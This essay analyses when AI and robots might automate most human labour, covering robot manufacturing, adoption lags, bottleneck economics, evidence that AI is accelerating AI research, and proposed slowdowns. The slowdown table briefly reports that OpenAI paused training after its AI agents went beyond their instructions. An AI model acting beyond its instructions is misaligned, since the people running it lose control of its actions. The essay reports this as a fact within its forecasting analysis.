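The start would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while annual robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery, and factories might hire more people. If production reached 20 million robots a year and then doubled annually, it would take less than six more years to make a billion.

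Doubling every year is only slightly faster than the 86% a year that Bank of America expects to 2030. The argument adds a reason why such growth might continue after the industry has become very large, when an industry would normally run out of workers and suppliers.

Some industrial tasks may be hard to automate and could hold back the rest. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would require those workers to have the right skills and live in the right places, or to be able to retrain and move. Shortages of raw materials matter less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

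Binder also says hardware is not the bottleneck, because people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld, and a capable AI could do as much with simple grippers. Tesla's trouble with hands may not contradict this, because Tesla is trying to build a hand that can do almost anything. A new factory could avoid needing such a hand by fixing tools to robot arms, but a plumbing robot would have to work with whatever plumbing a house already has.

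JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that people often assume better AI will produce futuristic technology, without analysing how hard that technology is to build. This objection is a serious problem for Davidson and Hadshar's nanotechnology estimate, because nobody has built nanotechnology in the form they describe. It is less serious for Binder's estimate, which relies on existing production methods.

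The weakest step in Binder's argument is the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot well enough for skilled physical work. Language models did badly when Anthropic had them control a robot arm directly. Binder would answer that today's models are not AGI. But if AI takes years longer to master dexterity than desk work, the yearly doubling can't begin until robots can mine materials and build and repair machines with little human help. It could begin before robots can do nursing, since an economy can build more factories without automating its hospitals.

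## Why adoption takes longer than invention

Once machines can do a job cheaply and factories have made enough of them, employers still have to buy them and reorganise the work. The adoption lag is the time from when a technology first works at a competitive price to when it does most of the work it could do. This lag often lasted decades for the major technologies of the industrial age, but recent digital technologies have spread in years. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, especially in desk work. How much faster depends largely on how many tasks in each job still need a person.

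### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. It covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, with large differences between technologies.

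| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These figures measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so they don't match the adoption lag exactly. They include years when the technology couldn't yet compete. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, for example, and for decades afterwards batteries were too weak or too expensive. But the figures leave out the time between a technology's arrival and its widespread use. Developing economies that have adopted a technology use it only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

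Adoption lags have become shorter, but the drop in the table is larger than the real one. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 can't have a measured lag of more than 14 years. Fink and colleagues also measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Even so, personal computers and the internet clearly spread faster than tractors. Differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for about 28%, so a forecast for AI depends heavily on which earlier technology AI is assumed to resemble.

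### The argument that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades, which they present as the median outcome.

The main analogy in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electric motor. Inventors had developed practical motors by the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, according to a summary with the same title. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the work changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the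 order the work required. To do that, they needed new buildings and managers who knew how to run them.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the path from the laboratory to everyday use into four steps. After researchers invent a model that reads X-rays well, for example, a company has to turn it into a product that works with hospital records. Radiologists then have to choose to use it, and the hospital has to change its procedures, including who signs the report and who is responsible for mistakes. Better models speed up the first step, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last to stay slow because it requires many people to agree.

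They therefore don't expect AI progress to stall, and faster progress wouldn't prove them wrong. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish between giving people access to AI and people changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures describe much weaker models than today's, so they are better evidence that access doesn't guarantee use than of how widely people use AI now.

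### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

Electricity needed power stations and wiring, but AI reaches users over networks and devices they already have. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within a month. Narayanan and Kapoor say ChatGPT took two months to reach that number, and they consider the number almost irrelevant. They argue that many early users were simply curious, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They concede that instant delivery has probably made adoption slightly faster.

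Software provides stronger evidence, because researchers can see the work itself. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 30 million batches of changes by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States. That is very fast adoption for a technology only a few years old. But programmers already work at computers, understand the tools and can test the results, so other occupations will probably take longer.

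Unlike an electric motor, AI may also be able to help install itself. An AI that can do office work could document a firm's procedures, write software to connect its systems and train its staff. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a slow start, since AI's effects could begin gradually without following the pattern of past technologies. The objection is especially relevant to full automation. Past lags were long partly because people had to learn new skills and redesign their workplaces, and a machine that could do every job could do that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and they don't try to predict what would follow the world they describe.

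However, an AI system can't install itself in a firm that keeps its records on paper. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 work tasks firms could economically automate with current technology in each of 124 economies. The share ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of all tasks could be automated under American conditions but not local ones. Automation seemed more feasible where firms had machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where work relied on local knowledge and trust. These are a model's judgements, but they predicted firms' actual use of technology better than scores that ignored the country.

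*When will the disruption of labor occur* (2026), by RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, gives a much shorter lag than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It states that once a technology is cheaper and more capable than what it replaces, adoption typically takes 15 to 20 years. Its main example is the working horse, which went from providing most road travel to providing a tiny fraction of it in 15 years.

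RethinkX assumes that adoption follows an S-curve, which in its simplest form is

share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date when adoption reaches half and k sets the speed. The curve is symmetrical, so machines would be doing most of the work after about eight to ten years. If AI became cheaper and better than bookkeepers in 2030, it would do most bookkeeping by about 2040 and nearly all of it by 2045 to 2050. This is only a rough guide. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow such a curve once one counts how intensively each adopter uses them.

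RethinkX's 15 to 20 years can be consistent with Comin and Hobijn's 45, because RethinkX starts counting later, once a technology is cheaper and more capable than what it replaces. People can disagree about when that happened, so the rule is hard to test. RethinkX also expects robots to have largely finished replacing human labour by 2045. By its own rule, they would have to be cheaper and more capable than people by 2030 at the latest. That looks much too early for most manual work, because today's robots typically take several times as long as a person and struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

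### Why the slowest task limits output

Economists use the weak-link argument to explain why a very productive technology can have a modest effect on output. The argument applies when tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one achieves little without more of the others. The slowest task then limits the whole job.

Suppose an accountant needs 40 hours to prepare a set of accounts, divided equally among ten tasks. AI makes nine of the tasks almost instant, but the accountant still has to spend four hours with the client. In a 40-hour week, the accountant can now prepare ten sets of accounts instead of one. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that number, because the client meetings fill the week. In general,

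output multiple = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of working time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that part. If p is 0.9, making those tasks ten times faster raises output 5.3 times, and making them a hundred times faster raises it 9.2 times. To get beyond ten, AI has to take over some of the remaining work. If p rises to 0.99, the limit rises to a hundred.

The example favors AI by assuming that nobody has to check the results. If checking took another four hours per set, the accountant could prepare only five sets a week. Even then, one accountant could do the work of five, which could eliminate many jobs if clients wanted no more accounts than before. The weak-link argument therefore shows that employers will need some people in an occupation until machines can do its last task, not that most jobs are safe.

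### Two studies of programmers

Programming is a good test of the argument because each stage leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

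| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the code review and release preparation that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions.

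In their model, even an unlimited supply of free code would multiply the next stage's output by no more than (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises for each 1% of extra code. The limit is 1.26 times if θ is 0.5 and 2.15 times if θ is 0.9. These limits are much lower than the accountant's tenfold limit because the model holds human effort at later stages fixed, whereas the accountant moved the freed hours to client meetings. A firm that moved its programmers from writing code to reviewing it could do better than the model predicts.

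Part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may come from the measurements. AI can write long-winded code, which inflates the count of lines, and one release can contain more improvements than another. But the shortfall also appears in app use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public coding activity grew in 99% of the 184 economies it covers, but does not establish how much more usable software resulted.

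*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 pull requests in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, ten months after the order.

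The order itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they kept using it. He and his colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. They give a range because they can't tell how much of a company-wide rise in early 2026 was due to AI. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. The company had unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic managers, so most other companies would probably take longer.

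As output grew, reviewing became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by having AI review more of them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that measure can miss defects that appear slowly.

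The company loosened this bottleneck within months, far faster than factory owners rebuilt their factories. It moved quickly because AI could do some of the reviewing and managers let it. Neither study shows that customers got twice as much useful software. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found at the release stage and among users may be harder to remove than the one in review, since a company can't make people want more apps.

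### Competition from firms built around AI

All this evidence on bottlenecks comes from people who added AI to existing ways of working. A new firm could design its whole process around AI, with few steps that require a person, and charge less. Established firms would then have to copy it or lose customers, so their own slowness would delay adoption less.

Results from He and colleagues give this objection some support. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. All the repositories belonged to one established company, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about new firms.

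Competition is better at removing bottlenecks that persist out of habit than those that exist because AI can't yet do a task. A new accounting firm would still need somebody to meet clients, so it would face the same tenfold limit as its older rivals. Customers also take time to trust a new supplier, and in some fields laws or permits restrict who may do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more documents, the court has more to read but doesn't necessarily decide more cases.

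If AI could do every task in an occupation, the weak-link limit would disappear and the lag would depend on how fast AI-based firms could grow. Suppose such firms start with 1% of a market. If their share doubles every year, they pass half the market in just under six years. If it doubles every two years, they take a little over eleven. The faster rate is plausible for bookkeeping, where a firm can expand by renting more computing power. Even the slower rate may be optimistic for a building company or a hospital, which also needs premises and robots.

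## The argument for a date about a decade away, and its rivals

Machines could be doing nearly all human work by the late 2030s if AI masters computer-based work within a few years and then helps people design and build enough capable robots. That is decades earlier than 2116, the date AI researchers gave for full automation of labour. The argument for it has four premises:

1. AI does nearly all computer-based work within about four years.
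2. That AI speeds up the software and design of robots, which learn nearly all manual work a few years later.
3. Factories multiply the robots over several more years.
4. Employers adopt machines wherever they are cheaper than people.

Whether this adds up to a decade depends on how long each step takes and how many of them can happen at once.

### How well the premises hold up

Recent progress makes the premise about computer-based work plausible. By November 2026 AI could finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, and the length of the tasks it could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. On OpenAI's own research, though, agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it comes this century. Anyone who agrees with them has to reject the premise about computer-based work, whatever they think about robots.

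AI that could do every desk job could also do the desk work of robotics, such as writing control software, building simulations, designing grippers and studying thousands of failed attempts. But it couldn't make a gear wear out sooner in a durability test, or film people cooking in more kitchens. The weak-link argument applies here too. If desk work takes up half the time needed to develop a robot, even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed of development. That share probably varies a lot from one part of a robot to another. Figure, for example, trains its robot's balance entirely in simulation, but its Index footage has to come from real people at work.

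The forecasts of robot sales don't support the premise about factories. Even if production grew 86% a year after 2030, there wouldn't be enough robots to replace the world's manual workers until about 2039, or later if the robots worked more slowly than people. Replacing those workers by the mid-2030s would take even faster growth, perhaps from robots that build robots.

The premise about adoption is the safest, partly because it covers only places where machines are cheaper than workers. Many of the world's manual workers earn about $3 an hour, so a date based on this premise may be right for Germany but much too early for Ethiopia.

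### Which steps can happen at the same time

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date, so only a delay on that chain moves the date. When a house is being built, late foundations delay everything after them, but a late delivery of windows may not delay the finish, because the builder can order them while the walls are going up.

The table adds up the four steps in three ways, counting from the end of 2026. The durations are illustrations, not forecasts.

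| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns nearly all computer-based work | 2 years | 4 years | 15 years |
| Robots then learn nearly all manual work | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| Factories build enough robots | 5 years | 9 years | 20 years |
| Employers adopt them | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| **Total if each step waits for the last** | 10 years (2036) | 21 years (2047) | 60 years (2086) |
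| **Total if factories expand once AI can do desk work** | 8 years (2034) | 15.5 years (2042) | 42.5 years (2069) |
| **Total if factories expand from now** | 6 years (2032) | 11.5 years (2038) | 32.5 years (2059) |

In the last two rows, half of the adoption happens while factories are still building robots. With the middle durations, the four steps take 21 years or 11.5, depending only on how much they overlap.

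The 11.5 years is possible only if companies expand their factories before they know what the finished robot will look like. Tesla is trying this with its production line in Fremont, even though Optimus's hands still cause trouble. But most companies can't afford to build robots without orders, and a design change could force them to refit the factory. The nine years for factories is also close to Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could build a billion robots, but that estimate assumes very capable AI already exists. Factories that start without it would probably grow more slowly. The middle durations therefore fit a date of about 2042 better than 2038.

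The critical path also determines whether faster or slower AI would change the final date. Suppose factories expand from now and take nine years, while AI and robot skills together take seven. AI could then arrive two years late without delaying the final date. If factories start expanding only once AI can do desk work, each year's delay to AI delays the final date by a year. With the long durations and factories expanding from now, AI and robot skills take 25 years and factories only 20, so expanding factories faster wouldn't bring the final date forward.

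### AI that does AI research

People who expect an earlier date usually think that AI will shorten these steps by automating AI research. AI companies already use their best models to write code and run experiments. The resulting improvements make the next model more capable, or let the company run more copies of it on the same chips, so more research can be done in the next round. But each round is also harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the effort needed for each new improvement.

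The usual way to express this condition is a number, r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and research effort rises in step with software efficiency. In the simplest model, each doubling of the total research done then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time. If r is 0.7, each takes about 23% longer, and the acceleration fades.

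With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, an endless series of doublings would fit into less than two years. In reality, software would reach some limit first. The distance to that limit matters as much as r does, because a loop that stops after three doublings wouldn't change the date of full automation much.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known simulation of this loop is the AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project. It has three stages. AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company. It then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, automated researchers keep improving AI until they run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips. The model has 33 parameters, some based on data and others on its designers' intuition, and it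 runs many simulations with different values for them.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described a simpler way to date the first stage, using how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speedup, minus one, grows exponentially:

months until coding is automated = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the speedup today, U is the speedup at which AI could replace all the programmers, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put these at 2, 20 and 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's speedup, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study published in February measured 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.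 A speedup of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

In August, taking everything into account, the three forecasters gave median dates for automated coding of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Eli Lifland, who gave the latest date, also saw a 10% chance that automated coding would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo's date had been moving earlier all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

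The group changed its view much more sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

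### titotal's criticism and the reply

titotal, the blogger who wrote about the mistake in the LEAP survey, had earlier criticised the model the group published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in that year. One version of that model assumed that AI's time horizon would double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

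4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, wherever it starts. Another critic tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coding. titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for such an influential assumption, and that many other curves fitted the data equally well.

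The forecasters agreed that the model had errors and paid titotal $500 for finding some of them. Fixing the problems that titotal and another reviewer had found moved Lifland's median for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029. But the forecasters defended the shape of the curve. AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that a flawed model is still better than intuition alone.

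That defence is a reason to expect the curve to accelerate eventually, but it doesn't justify the 10% or establish when the acceleration begins. The newer model is more careful and allows other curves, but it also underestimated the speedup. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November 2026 AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now believes it is. Lifland and his colleagues haven't been able to work out why. They got one of their new dates, February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, by keeping only the simulations that matched the new evidence. Those simulations were very unusual, so the date deserves less trust than the simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

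METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters and gives a later date, with a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. It dates from February, before most of this year's acceleration, but it shows that a forecast of very powerful AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the details of a 33-parameter model.

### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

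The evidence behind the November forecasts came from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and his colleagues infer from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

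The estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly caused by AI. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But one doubling doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI could double the speed of research once and then yield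 smaller and smaller gains.

Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, but the cause may have been reasoning training rather than help from AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of AI capabilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

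METR's results fit parts of this explanation. Its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, as one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. METR also thought that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. But its 80% figure refers to autumn 2026, and a late start on reasoning models doesn't explain why AI's contribution would have grown since then.

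### The fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence by publishing the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

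Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. If the losses here use natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year before February and about 14% a year afterwards.

A sevenfold acceleration in this number doesn't mean AI became useful seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. GPT-5.2 is far more capable because of reinforcement learning and other later training, which pretraining loss leaves out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about loss for Anthropic. Two broad indices of what finished models can do show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan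 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap: models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

The old rate may also have been unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used computing power it had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from around the time of the break in similar terms. If gw is right, the rapid fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The set of code was also small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could distort the earlier part of the trend.

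The loss data therefore show that pretraining has started to improve quickly again, which makes early dates for computer-based work more likely. They don't show that AI caused the improvement. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence for that, despite the redactions, because METR looked at how the company's researchers worked.

Even if automated research succeeds in 2027, factories still have to build the robots. Suppose AI masters desk work in one year instead of the four in the table's middle column. If factories start expanding only after that, the final date moves from 2042 to 2039. If they start expanding now, the date doesn't change, because it then depends only on how long the expansion takes. To bring full automation to the early 2030s, AI would also have to speed up the construction of factories, mines and power stations.

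### The argument for several decades

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI and a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades and expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 2045. AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted, such as staying on course through a long project. Erdil argued that major new abilities had come with enormous increases in computing power, and that companies could not keep multiplying their spending for much longer. Erdil did not expect automated researchers to make up for slower growth in computing power, because research also needs experiments and data, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

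Evidence from 2026 counts against part of Erdil's argument. AI has become much better at long projects, and METR found that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that research can speed up without a matching increase in chips. So 2045 now looks late for desk work. The argument is still persuasive for manual work, because robots need data from the physical world and have only begun to transfer their skills to new tasks.

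The dispute about experiments matters most for the research loop. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides improvements in AI methods into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of computing power. His team combined three improvements of the first kind in a small model, which then reached the same loss with 3.5 times less computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models but by little or nothing in small ones. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to improvements that depend on scale. If that is right, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could have thousands of ideas but no way to test which ones work at scale.

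The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. It trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used about 31 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale.

Davidson accepts that dependence on scale makes runaway acceleration less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient, but some of that gain depends on the company having more computing power in 2026. With its 2025 computing power, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient. In logarithms, that lowers the growth in efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of r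 above about 1.3 would still be above 1 after the correction. Only the AI companies have the data to replace these numbers with real ones, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

Better data may matter more than better methods. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. Their models were too small to reveal improvements that work only in large models, so methods probably contributed more in the largest ones. The result could favour either side, because AI can filter text and write new examples quickly but can't quickly produce records of how a patient recovered or how a bridge aged.

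### How long chips and data centres take

Companies could overcome the shortage of experiments by buying more chips, but larger purchases take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the time between deciding to invest and having the computing power available grows with the size of the investment.

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
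| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in mid-2025, and this was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035. The 2035 date assumes that investors wait to see whether one round of spending pays off before they commit to the next. Governments or very confident investors might not wait. Construction can also be fast, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

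LEAP's experts also expect data centre construction to be fairly slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports their median forecast as 92 gigawatts of very large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. Computing power will grow faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity and AI companies can take a larger share of that capacity.

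AI progress didn't slow down in 2026, but this is only weak evidence against the argument from lead times. Epoch AI had said companies could keep increasing the computing power for training fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking it from other uses. That period ends between mid-2026 and mid-2027, so any slowdown should become visible soon. If automated researchers then keep up the pace while the stock of chips grows more slowly, the argument that research depends on computing power will look much weaker.

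Chips could also limit how many AI workers there are once AI can do every desk job. If companies order new chip factories only at the end of 2030, once it's clear that AI can do the work, the chips will arrive around 2035, so some office workers would keep their jobs for a few extra years. The date when AI and robots could do all human work wouldn't change if robot factories needed until 2039 anyway.

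## The kinds of deliberate slowdown that have been proposed

In 2026, AI companies and researchers proposed many ways to slow AI development, and some companies tried them. The mildest is a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The strongest are international agreements that would hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, for a decade or longer. Nearly all the proposals are meant to keep people in control of AI, so any delay in automating jobs would be mostly a side effect.

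A deliberate slowdown is a choice by companies or governments to develop or deploy AI more slowly than they could. A company makes this choice when it leaves working chips idle or moves its best researchers to other work, but not when it lacks the chips to go faster while it waits two years for a data centre. A government can also choose to impose a shortage on another country's companies, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports to China. Whether a slowdown is a choice or a shortage matters for forecasts because a company that chose to slow down can speed up again whenever it likes.

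### What a slowdown can limit

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the proposals into limits on resources, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Sorting them by the activity they restrict is more useful for forecasting automation, because the activity determines which step towards full automation a proposal could delay.

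| What it limits | Example | Trigger | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a new model to build the next | Dario Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | The government | 60 to 90 days at first, or longer if an agency decides |
| Training of stronger models | OpenAI's September 2026 pause | AI agents went beyond their instructions | OpenAI itself | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards, less than two weeks later |
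| Research compute | A cap on computing power for AI research | None, since it applies all the time | The government | Until the government raises or lifts the cap |
| Capability beyond a set level | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's limits | A model reaches the agreed level | Not stated | Until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |
| Deployment | OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests | OpenAI itself | OpenAI released a later model instead |

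Supporters of the milder measures call them "pacing" to distinguish them from a pause. Leicht describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, and regards halting progress and restarting it later as a blunder. He also distinguishes pacing from safety law, which needn't slow anyone down if every model passes its tests. A speed limit would hold back even those models.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

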